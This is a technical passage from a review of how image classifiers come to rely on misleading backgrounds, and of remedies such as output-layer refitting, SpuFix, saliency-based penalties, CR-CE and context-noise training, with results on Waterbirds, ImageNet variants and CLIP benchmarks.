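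Each fit used a balanced subset of about 500 validation images, far fewer than the 2,048 features, so the output layer could easily overfit. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore added a penalty that sets many weights to zero and averaged the weights from ten random subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%.

The choice of refitting images also matters:

| Images used to refit the output layer | Worst-group accuracy |
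|---|---|
| Training images, classes balanced by resampling | 74.5% |
| Training images, groups balanced by resampling | 76.5% |
| Training images, groups balanced by subsampling | 90.2% |
| Validation images, groups balanced by subsampling | 92.9% |

Balancing the classes made no difference because most waterbirds still appeared on water and most landbirds on land. The two subsampling results also came from a different fitting procedure, so subsampling may not explain the whole improvement over resampling. Validation images work better than training images for retraining the output layer because the encoder has already fitted the rare training images, and the features of those images no longer resemble the features of new images from the same group.

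The encoder didn't need to train on unusual combinations of bird and background. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the encoder's training data, worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. Refitting the output layer on images from all four groups raised that accuracy to 89.9%. Roder and Schweighofer's much lower figure of 15.1% came from a test where the output layer was also trained without the unusual combinations.

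### Encoding a feature and using it

A network encodes a feature if a simple classifier can recover it from the encoder's output, and uses the feature if changing it in the image changes the prediction. To test the difference, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with a weaker or stronger link between bird and background, then measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

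| Training images with a matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well on a plain grey background, but the stronger link greatly increased the errors caused by a conflicting background.

ImageNet-9 shows a similar pattern with more varied objects. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet and, as a baseline, fitted a new output layer to the original images in the nine broad classes. The resulting network scored 92% on objects against black backgrounds but 86% on objects against random backgrounds. So for at least 6% of the objects, the network could answer correctly from the object alone but failed when a random background was added.

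Refitting the output layer on images with random backgrounds considerably improved accuracy on those images, so the layer's original weights must have caused part of the problem. A cluttered background might also cause such errors by disrupting the encoder's object features, but a new output layer couldn't easily repair that damage. The share of predictions that stayed the same when the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. Refitting instead on a mixture of original and random backgrounds raised the share to 93.1% and preserved most of the accuracy on original images.

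The results were similar for ViT-B/16, though its accuracy on original images fell slightly. Neither network improved much on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The main difficulty there is the objects' unfamiliar appearance, so giving less weight to the background does little to make predictions more reliable.

#### What recovery can and cannot prove

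Retraining the output layer sometimes lets a classifier use a feature that the rest of the network was never trained to detect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an encoder only on pictures of the digits 0 and 1, then refitted the output layer on images with a digit in the top half and a coat or dress in the bottom half. The resulting classifier distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy. With cars and trucks in the bottom half instead, accuracy was only 61.4%.

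Recovery is therefore stronger evidence when it exceeds such a baseline. Encoders trained on both halves of the image exceeded it when the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of training images. When the digit always matched, the baseline did about as well on clothing and vehicles, so recovery was not clear evidence that training had taught the encoder those object features.

An encoder can also retain background information that has little effect on the prediction. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) divides the effect of a background change on a class score into contributions from different parts of the network. If one group of features raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 2, the net effect is only 1, even though both groups respond strongly to the background. In a ResNet-18 trained on pet photographs, the effects of features with positive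 and negative output weights partly cancelled in at least 248 of 444 images.

Shu also made selected units in ViT-B/16 respond 10% less to background changes. For one group of 384 units, this increased the background's effect on one comparison between classes and reduced it on another. For a second group, the effects were reversed, so whether a unit strengthens the background's influence seems to depend on which classes are being compared.

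This only tentatively supports the distinction between encoding and use. The work is a single-author preprint, and the largest of these average effects was about 0.0004 in the difference between two class scores, which would change a probability of 50% by about 0.01 percentage points. In the same transformer, the effects of background textures didn't cancel measurably more than those of random changes. Cancellation also doesn't guarantee correct predictions, since blurring the pet photographs strengthened it but lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 25.9%.

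### Correcting known features with SpuFix

The output layer can also be corrected without refitting it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuFix, which targets context features that can trigger a class when the object is absent. For example, several ImageNet classifiers label a bird feeder "hummingbird" when the picture contains no hummingbird.

To find these features, the program multiplies each encoder feature by its weight for the class. The products add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the main patterns in how the products vary across the class's training images. One pattern for hummingbirds corresponds to a feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training images.

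A person examines ten patterns for each class. For each pattern, they look at the training images that show it most strongly, heat maps, and an image generated to maximise it. The generated image is meaningful only if the network has had adversarial training, since a standard network would produce noise. Checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 harmful features in 230 classes remained.

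SpuFix removes their positive contributions from the class score:

corrected score = original score − sum of max(contribution, 0) over the harmful features

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a bee on a feeder 9 for "hummingbird" and 7 for "bee", and the feeder contributes 4 points to the hummingbird score. SpuFix removes those 4 points, which lowers the hummingbird score to 5, so the classifier predicts "bee".

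The correction transfers to other networks without more human labelling. For each harmful feature, the program finds the direction in the new network's weighted features that varies most closely with the original feature across the class's training images. It then removes the positive contribution along that direction.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested SpuFix on 75 images for each of 100 classes, all showing the harmful feature without the object. They used AUC to measure how well the class probability separates these images from real examples of the class. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

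| Network | Average AUC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 → 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 → 0.819 | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 → 0.859 | 81.1% → 81.1% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 → 0.925 | 86.0% → 85.9% |

The gain was largest for the ResNet-50 in which the researchers found the features, and small for the more accurate networks. The test images also favour SpuFix, because the researchers selected them using the same patterns that it removes.

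SpuFix doesn't correct every error caused by context. Contributions are measured relative to the class average, so a missing feeder can lower the hummingbird score. SpuFix leaves these negative contributions unchanged. It can stop a pasture from triggering the label "cow", but it doesn't make up for the lower "cow" score when a cow is on a beach instead of a pasture.

### When the context is unknown or the object feature is missing

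All four methods require someone to identify the misleading context, either by labelling groups or by inspecting features. Suppose brightness also matches the class in 90% of the images in every Waterbirds group. Balancing land and water backgrounds does not remove that correlation. Brightness still contributes log-odds of 2.2, so the network may fail when the lighting changes.

Some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice, introduced by Evan Liu and colleagues in 2021, trains a second network with more weight on the training images that a first network misclassified, which stand in for the rare groups. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, but choosing its settings still required group labels on the validation images. They also describe a 2023 method by Shikai Qiu and colleagues that refits the output layer on held-out training images,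 with more weight on those with a high loss. This reduces the need for group labels, but a blurred photograph or a wrong label can also cause a high loss.

Refitting can't help much if the encoder lacks a good object feature. In the two-signal example, if the object signal were 0.05 instead of 1, a conflicting background would still cause an error, with a score of 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. Setting the background weight to zero would correct the answer, but noise could easily reverse it because the margin would be only 0.05.

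Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit when they trained the Waterbirds encoder from scratch. Refitting the output layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. An encoder trained on ImageNet and never on Waterbirds reached 88.7% after refitting. Much of the method's success on Waterbirds therefore depends on bird features learned from ImageNet, because the 4,795 Waterbirds training images are too few to learn them well. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, an encoder trained from scratch reached 85.0%.

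The encoder's object feature can also weaken as the misleading cue becomes more reliable. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks to classify coloured digits, then retrained the output layer on images where colour didn't predict the class. Worst-group accuracy was 93.8% when colour had matched the class in 80% of the original training images, 91.6% at 95% and 77.3% at 100%. Standard training reached 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated.

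Retraining more of the network could let it learn features it lacks, but a small balanced set may not contain enough images for this. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on balanced Waterbirds validation images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the output layer. When they started from ImageNet weights and adjusted the whole network on the balanced images, it was 89.3%.

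## Training objectives that penalise reliance on context

Ordinary training images are more plentiful than balanced ones. If someone marks the object in them, the training objective can discourage the network from using everything else:

total loss = classification loss + λ × influence of the pixels outside the object mask

With λ = 0, this is standard training. With a very large λ, the network can remove the penalty by giving every image the same output. A value in between that works well can be hard to find. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), training with a penalty called ActDiff did worse than standard training on real X-rays when the test data resembled the training data. The researchers suspected that even the smallest λ they had tried, 0.0001, was too large.

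The methods differ mainly in how they measure the context's influence on the prediction. Some measure how much the output changes when pixels change slightly, some use a map that divides the prediction among image regions, and others alter the context and measure the loss again.

### Penalties on input gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised this gradient on pixels the network should ignore:

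penalty = Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

Here x_nd is pixel d of image n, p_nk is the probability the network gives class k, and A_nd is 1 for pixels to ignore and 0 for the rest. The penalty doesn't reward large gradients on the object, because even a good classifier can have small gradients on images far from its decision boundary.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on 5 × 5-pixel images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and three pixels at the top all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A small network consistently learned the corner rule, but it learned the top-pixel rule instead when they penalised gradients at the corners. They needed masks marking the corners for about 5% of the images, or for 50 images (0.2%) if every training step included some of them.

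They also added a grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade corresponded to the digit in training but was random in testing. Without the penalty, test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. They report that the penalty overcame the problem, though a grey square is a much simpler context feature than a landscape.

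### Penalties on the relevance maps of transformers

Input gradients are less stable in vision transformers. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, instead penalised a relevance map R, which combines gradients with attention values to score each part of the image:

penalty = 2 · mean[(R · (1 − S))²] + 0.3 · mean[(R · S − 1)²]

S is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The first term lowers relevance on the background, and the second term spreads relevance over the object. The second term has a small weight so that the model can still rely mainly on distinctive parts. The total loss is 0.8 times this penalty plus 0.2 times a classification loss that uses the model's own predicted class as the label.

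They fine-tuned seven transformers on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy for ViT-B.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 16.0% | 35.1% |
| Gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues | 81.9% | 18.9% | 38.1% |
| Relevance penalty, human masks | 80.3% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| Relevance penalty, automatic masks | 80.4% | 23.0% | 40.8% |

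Averaged across the seven models, the relevance penalty with human masks lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on ImageNet but raised it by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet. Chefer and colleagues found the gradient penalty hard to tune on transformers, so the comparison may understate how well that penalty can work.

These gains can't all be credited to weaker reliance on the background. The loss also rewards confident predictions and using more of the object, and ObjectNet varies viewpoints as well as backgrounds.

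Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, replaced the object mask with a mask of concepts that help to identify the class. A language model suggests concepts, such as "long beak", and Grounded SAM finds them in the image. The penalty is

penalty = −0.5 · mean of log R over concept pixels − 1.2 · mean of log(1 − R) over other pixels

They also used 1,500 training images and reported higher accuracy for three transformers on five shifted test sets, including on classes left out of fine-tuning. Concept masks worked better than masks of whole objects.

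However, the concepts can include context, such as a branch for a lorikeet or water for a duck, so the method may preserve a correlation that misleads the model when a duck is on land. None of the five test sets changes the background alone, so the results don't show how often this happens.

### Losses on images with altered context

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, trained networks to classify images correctly after adding noise outside the object features:

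min over w of E[L(x + z ⊙ (1 − c), y; w)]

Here z is random Gaussian noise, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask c is 1 on object features and 0 elsewhere. Unlike the general form, this objective has no separate penalty. It requires the network to give the right label for the altered image, whereas a penalty on the difference between two outputs would be zero even if both were wrong in the same way.

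Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, kept the ordinary loss and added the loss under the worst change to the context:

L(x, y; w) + λ · max over ε with ‖ε‖∞ ≤ κ of L(x + ε ⊙ m, y; w)

The mask m is 1 on the context, and κ limits how much each pixel value can change. This is adversarial training confined to the context, so the object stays intact even with a large κ that would destroy it in ordinary adversarial training.

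Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on Salient ImageNet-1M to compare noise with a gradient penalty. Their penalty uses the gradient of the classification loss instead of the gradient of the log-probabilities.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with noise on the context |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% |
| Noise on the context | 73.7% | 59.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% |
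| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% |

Training with noise helped more than the gradient penalty, and combining them helped most. The test favours noise training because both use the same kind of corruption. Noise training's score also varied widely across its four runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The networks tended to overfit to the noise, so Singla and colleagues left the noise out of randomly chosen batches.

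### Context-regularised cross-entropy

Setpal and Liu (2026) changed the classification loss in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. Their method, CR-CE, begins with HiResCAM, a saliency method that divides a class score among the cells of a convolutional network's last feature map. For the networks they consider, the cell values add up to the score.

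A map for one class can be misleading because the probabilities depend on differences between class scores. Suppose a photograph shows a cow on grass, and the cells over each region contribute these amounts:

| Region | Cow score | Camel score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | −2 | 5 |

The cow map gives the grass no importance, yet the grass supplies four of the five points that separate cow from camel. Setpal and Liu therefore use the difference between two class maps, which they call a ContrastiveCAM. If A_k is the map for class k and t is the true class, the difference map is C_k = A_t − A_k. Their loss for one image is

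ℓ = log Σ_k exp( Σ_ij [ −H_ij (C_k)_ij + (1 − H_ij) |(C_k)_ij| ] )

where H_ij is 1 if cell (i, j) belongs to the object and 0 if it belongs to the context. Replacing |(C_k)_ij| with −(C_k)_ij would give ordinary cross-entropy. The absolute value means that context raises the loss even when it supports the right answer. In the cow example, ordinary cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.007, while CR-CE is log(1 + e^(−1+4)) = 3.05. If the grass contributed nothing, both would be 0.31. CR-CE has no λ to tune.

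Setpal and Liu fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and compared CR-CE with standard training and five other methods. GALS steers GradCAM maps toward the object, EBL penalises positive saliency on the context, and ABN adds an attention module. CFA and Context Masking use the masks to alter features or images. The table shows results with a 14 × 14 feature map, and its third column gives the best result among the other methods tested in each row.

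| Test images | Standard training | Best other method | CR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, matching background | 98.5% | 97.4% | 94.4% |
| Waterbirds, conflicting background | 38.4% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet | 82.3% | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-BG | 74.7% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| Spawrious, hardest version | 79.8% | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| Hard-ImageNet | 95.8% | 96.0% | 88.5% |

The Waterbirds training set had no images in which the background conflicted with the bird. On Waterbirds, CR-CE's lead over CFA, the next-best method, is smaller than CFA's variation between runs. Setpal and Liu left the hyperparameter λ at 1 for GALS, EBL and ABN, so tuning it might narrow CR-CE's lead over those methods.

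Ordinary accuracy fell by about one point on ImageNet but by seven on Hard-ImageNet, which has 15 classes whose objects are usually small and appear in typical surroundings. The ImageNet drop also depended on the network, and was 3.6 points with the smaller ResNet-18 but 0.3 with EfficientNetV2. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took up to 6.1 hours on one GPU, compared with 5.5 for standard training.

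Setpal and Liu also combined standard training with simple background replacement. This combination reached 92.7% on Waterbirds with conflicting backgrounds, well above CR-CE, but only 32.2% on the hardest version of Spawrious. Roder and Schweighofer's more elaborate replacement method improved accuracy on most versions of Spawrious, so the way Setpal and Liu made their composite images probably contributed to the low score.

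### Does a better map mean a better decision?

Ross and colleagues argued that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. Chefer and colleagues' fine-tuning shows why this condition matters. When they left out the classification term, the relevance maps came to resemble the object masks, but accuracy plummeted.

Setpal and Liu's results allow a more direct test. They measured how much of each network's ContrastiveCAM lay on the context. These are the figures for the hardest version of Spawrious with a 7 × 7 feature map:

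| Training | Share of the map on context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.8% | 81.5% |
| GALS | 28.1% | 78.7% |
| EBL | 21.4% | 81.2% |
| CR-CE | 14.9% | 87.5% |

EBL halved the share on context without improving accuracy, and GALS lowered both the share and the accuracy. Setpal and Liu blame the older saliency methods that GALS and EBL use in training. They show a GALS-trained network whose HiResCAM highlights the object while its ContrastiveCAM shows that the context drives the prediction. But the shares in the table come from ContrastiveCAMs, so even by their own measure, a smaller share on context didn't guarantee more accurate predictions.

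#### Small gradients and large changes

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so penalising it may not stop a prediction from changing when the whole background is swapped. Suppose b measures how grassy a background is, from 0 for sand to 1 for grass, and the background adds 6b²(3 − 2b) − 3 to the log-odds of "cow". The gradient with respect to b is 36b(1 − b), which is zero at both ends, so a penalty on it would be zero for a cow on pure grass or pure sand. But replacing grass with sand lowers the log-odds by 6. If the animal contributes log-odds of 2, the probability of "cow" falls from 99% to 27%.

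Heo and colleagues prove a similar result for a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, with one object feature and one context feature. They derive a lower bound on how much the prediction changes when the context changes, even if the gradient for the context feature is zero at every training point. The bound grows with the change in context, and keeping it small requires a very smooth model, which may fit the object feature poorly. In a small neural network, they found a decision boundary that did not depend on the context feature near any training point but curved elsewhere.

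Training on altered contexts gives an upper bound instead:

change in prediction ≤ 2C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max

Here δ_max is the largest possible change in the context feature, f_max is the largest prediction, and α/β reflects how quickly the function can vary. C measures the gaps in training as the greatest distance, along the context feature, from any possible input to one on which the model has low loss. If training covers every context, C is zero and changing the context has no effect.

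Saturation is another problem for penalties on the gradient of the classification loss, such as Singla and colleagues' penalty. With two classes, this gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. A network can therefore shrink the gradient by becoming more confident, without relying less on the background.

#### Context information inside the object's cells

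Relevance penalties and CR-CE act on positions in the network, which don't correspond exactly to pixels. *FAME* (2026) shows that some positions in a ResNet-101's feature map draw on much of an animal's body and the surrounding background. Setpal and Liu prove that a position in the feature map doesn't influence the prediction if its ContrastiveCAM value is zero for every pair of classes. The proof doesn't extend to the pixels beneath that position, which may still influence the prediction.

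In an extreme case, a network could carry the signal for grass into the cells over the cow and set all the other cells to zero. The context penalty would then be zero, but replacing the grass could still change the prediction. Setpal and Liu say their method doesn't extend naturally to vision transformers because attention mixes information between patches.

Tests suggest that the CR-CE network still relies partly on context. On Waterbirds, less than 10% of the network's map lay on the context, but its accuracy was still 15 percentage points lower on conflicting backgrounds than on matching ones. When a grey rectangle hid the object in Hard-ImageNet, the network named the right class 32% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training and the 7% expected from guessing.

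Maps can also highlight regions that the network doesn't use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes a network trained so that it couldn't use the lower part of the image. Most methods in the GradCAM family still gave positive scores to that part. A training objective that penalises such scores would penalise the network for relying on regions it ignores.

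### Coverage and the cost of masks

A penalty on how much the output changes when the context changes targets reliance on context more directly, but only for the kinds of change included in training. Independent noise on each pixel is a poor substitute for new scenery because a network can average the noise out. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which D context inputs equal the label and one object input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with noise on the context inputs, the object input has a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 100, this weight falls from 0.5 with 100 context inputs to about 0.01 with 10,000.

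Training against the worst change makes it harder for a classifier to keep relying on context, but the usual search can miss that change. Interval methods can guarantee a bound on its effect, although Heo and colleagues recommend them only for networks with fewer than four layers. They got their best results by combining output and gradient penalties, and report that this reduced error by 20 to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

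All these methods need masks during training but not when classifying new images. The amount of annotation varies:

| Method | Masks in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | Pixels to ignore; 50 images were enough in the 5 × 5 test |
| Relevance penalty (Chefer and colleagues) | Object masks for 1,500 images, drawn by people or found automatically |
| Concept penalty (Elisha and colleagues) | Automatic concept masks for 1,500 images |
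| Noise on the context (Singla and colleagues) | Masks for about a million images, based on judgments of 5,000 features |
| CR-CE (Setpal and Liu) | A coarse object mask for every training image, often automatic |

Singla and colleagues made the million masks from the activation maps of network features instead of asking people to outline objects. For each of 5,000 pairs of class and feature, five workers judged whether the feature showed the main object or something else. The masks therefore have the weakness of feature maps described above.

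Setpal and Liu tested how mask errors affect CR-CE by rotating, moving and resizing the masks until they overlapped the originals by about 50%. With the 14 × 14 feature map, CR-CE's accuracy on conflicting Waterbirds backgrounds fell only from 79.1% to 76.1%. On the hardest version of Spawrious, it fell from 88.7% to 80.6%, which removed nearly all of the gain over standard training.

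## Architecture, pretraining and model size

Masks, context labels and balanced sets all take human work or extra computation. A developer has to choose the starting network's architecture, pretraining method and size anyway. If one of these choices reliably reduced reliance on context, it would take much less extra work or computation than the methods described so far.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

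In Moayeri and colleagues' noise tests on RIVAL10, the RFS of transformers, unlike that of ResNets, rose with the noise. This doesn't support the idea that transformers depend more on context because attention connects distant patches from the first layer on. Transformers with larger patches had lower RFS. Contrastive training lowered RFS in both families. It teaches an encoder to give similar features to matching inputs, such as two crops of one photograph or an image and its caption, and different features to other inputs.

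Architecture families rank differently across background-swap tests. On the best-rated classes of ImageNet-BG, ViT-L lost more than twice as much accuracy as ConvNeXt-L. In Nauen and colleagues' tests, ResNet-101's accuracy drop was between those of ViT-S and ViT-B.

Both results can be right, because random noise doesn't look like the scenery of another class. A transformer may classify images well when the background is damaged and still be misled by an intact background that suggests the wrong class. The networks in these comparisons also differ in training data, augmentation and size, so the results don't show that either family is better in general.

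### Different training for the same transformer

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (final version April 2026) avoids this confound by comparing three versions of ViT-B/16. The first was trained with labels. The second was trained with DINO, in which a student network learns without labels to match a teacher network. The third was trained with MAE, in which the network learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the image.

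The test removes one of the image's 196 patches at a time and records how much the probability of the true class drops. It then divides the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it. For example, if the largest drop is 0.10 outside the box (a patch of the branch) and 0.20 inside it (a patch of the bird), the ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second ratio compares the average drops.

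The researchers left out 11,221 ImageNet images in which the box covers nearly the whole image. They divided the rest into 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly and 12,458 that at least one model got wrong.

| Ratio, outside to inside the box | Labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall, all models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Average fall, all models correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
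| Largest fall, at least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average fall, at least one model wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The token-based study found clearly lower ratios for DINO on the images that all three models classified correctly, but DINO's advantage was much smaller on the harder images. The study attributes this advantage to DINO's teacher-student training, but that is a guess because it tested only one model for each training method. MAE did no better than training with labels on the easier images, so training without labels isn't enough to produce the difference.

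The ratios depend on the boxes, which can be wrong. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as context. Such errors probably don't explain the overall pattern, because replacing boxes with detailed masks usually changed the ratios by less than 0.05.

Removing one patch at a time can also miss evidence that many patches share. If fifty patches of grass all support "cow", removing one barely changes the prediction, even if the model would fail without any of the grass. So a low ratio means single patches outside the box matter little, but the scenery as a whole may still matter.

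The ratio of the largest falls was higher for small objects in every model. When the box covered at most 40 patches, the ratio was 0.64 for DINO and nearly 0.9 for the other two, even on images that all three classified correctly. For ping-pong balls, it averaged between 3.2 and 4.8. The models classified these pictures correctly, but the most influential patch was usually not on the ball.

### Object information in background positions

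The token-based study removes patches from the input, so it measures where the evidence comes from. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) instead examines where a trained transformer stores that evidence after attention has mixed the patches.

Many transformers have an extra vector, the CLS token, which gathers information from all the patches and goes to the output layer. Shi and colleagues define a patch score as the cosine similarity between a patch's final vector and the CLS token:

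patch score = (x · q) / (‖x‖ ‖q‖)

Here x is the patch's vector, and q is the CLS token or, for convolutional networks, the average over all positions. A second measure, Point-in-Box, is the share of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's box.

| Training | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4% | 42.7% |
| DINO | 71.1% | 45.3% |
| Images and captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% |

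In most images, then, the patch whose final vector in the transformer most resembles the summary of the whole image is in the background. Shi and colleagues call this "lazy aggregation" and describe background patches as shortcuts, but their masking test suggests that the model can classify images without those patches. When they hid the half of the image with the highest patch scores, ImageNet accuracy barely changed and sometimes rose slightly. Hiding the 70% of patches with the lowest scores cut accuracy by up to 60%.

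Attention probably copies information about the object into background positions, which is also Shi and colleagues' explanation. The vector for a patch of grass may then represent the cow. As with saliency maps, a high score in a background position therefore doesn't show that the prediction depends on background pixels.

The DINO results fit this reading. The transformer trained with DINO scored only 2.6 points higher on Point-in-Box than the one trained with labels, although the token-based study found a large difference between the two training methods when it removed patches from the input.

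Shi and colleagues attribute the copying to labels that describe the whole image without giving guidance about individual patches, and to attention that lets any patch affect any other. To test this, they trained one transformer with larger patches, which leaves fewer patches of pure background, and others with attention limited to nearby patches.

| Change | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
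| ViT-B, patches enlarged from 16 to 28 pixels | 62% → 55% | 44% → 52% |
| ViT-S, local attention in four layers | 72.3% → 71.7% | 50.1% → 52.1% |
| ViT-S, local attention in every layer | 72.3% → 63.9% | 50.1% → 59.8% |

Each change moved the highest score onto the object more often but lowered accuracy. Larger patches were also associated with lower RFS on RIVAL10, so Point-in-Box can improve while reliance on the background increases. This makes Point-in-Box a poor target for anyone who wants reliable predictions.

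Shi and colleagues' own remedy changes how the transformer forms its summary. For each feature, it averages only the patches whose values are most stable under a smoothing filter. This raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1% with labels and from 44.5% to 69.7% with DINO, without the large losses in accuracy. It also greatly improved the outlining of objects. The experiments don't include background swaps, so they don't show whether the new summary makes classification less dependent on context.

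### Why captions can teach a model about backgrounds

Vision-language models have an image encoder and a text encoder, which learn together from images and captions. CLIP's training takes a batch of pairs and asks which caption belongs to each image. For one image, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(v · t / τ) / Σ_j exp(v · t_j / τ) ]

where v is the image's list of features, called its embedding, t is the embedding of its own caption, t_j runs over all the captions in the batch and τ is a learned scale. CLIP adds the same loss for matching each caption to an image. SigLIP, a later method, makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every pair.

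Suppose one batch contains a cow in a pasture and a cow on a beach, and the captions mention both animal and place. An image encoder that ignores backgrounds gives the two captions equal scores. The right caption then gets a probability of at most one half, and the loss for that image can't fall below ln 2, or 0.69. Recording the background lowers the loss. Unlike the shortcuts in earlier sections, the beach is part of what the caption describes. It becomes a problem when someone later uses the same embedding to decide only whether the animal is a cow.

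### CounterAnimal and the causes of errors

Qizhou Wang and colleagues introduced the CounterAnimal dataset in 2024 to test how much CLIP depends on backgrounds. It contains photographs of 45 animal classes in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on ice and polar bears on grass. The drop in a model's accuracy from the common to the uncommon surroundings measures how much the model relies on backgrounds.

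*Concept Regions Matter* argues that accuracy can fall for other reasons. It describes the "easy" and "hard" sets as divided by CLIP's own accuracy, so CLIP would lose some accuracy on the "hard" set whatever made those images difficult. The animals also differ between the sets. Flamingos, for example, appear in different poses.

To find the causes of CLIP's errors, the study groups similar patches into clusters, blocks attention to one cluster at a time in every layer, and records how much this lowers the image's similarity to the predicted class description. It then compares the resulting map with an object mask. If the map mainly covers the background, the study attributes the error to the background.

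CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors were 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set, or 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard images. By this count, the background accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two sets. In about 60% of all the errors on CounterAnimal, the map lay on the animal but the model confused it with a similar class, as when CLIP labels a jaguar "cheetah".

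The objection is right that the whole loss can't be attributed to background reliance, but 1.4 points may be too low. The map accounts for only the predicted class's score, so it can miss context that separates two classes, like the grass in the earlier example of a cow and a camel. A map for "cheetah" could highlight the animal even if the surroundings decided the result by lowering the score for "jaguar". A fairer count would be based on the difference between the two scores.

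*Concept Regions Matter* also introduces COVAR, in which an image-editing model places objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings. This produced 33,000 images, and further edits to the size, angle and position of the objects brought the total to 396,000. CLIP's ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average when only the surroundings changed. The loss ranged from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of the total, about twice their share on CounterAnimal.

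Shrinking the object had the largest effect on background-driven errors. For a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered set of about a billion web images, these errors rose from 23.6% to 50.7% of all errors. Total errors also rose, so the share of all images with a background-driven error went from about 10% to 38%. Changing the viewpoint also caused many more errors, but the share due to the background stayed about the same. Equal losses of accuracy on two tests can therefore require different remedies.

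### Does a larger model rely less on context?

Developers often choose the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy, which tends to be a large one. In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues examined whether choosing this way also protects against misleading context. They tested 194 vision-language models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights). The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

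| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tended to be better at recognition in general, but size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). Using 80 different phrasings of the class descriptions raised the correlation to 0.19, which is still weak.

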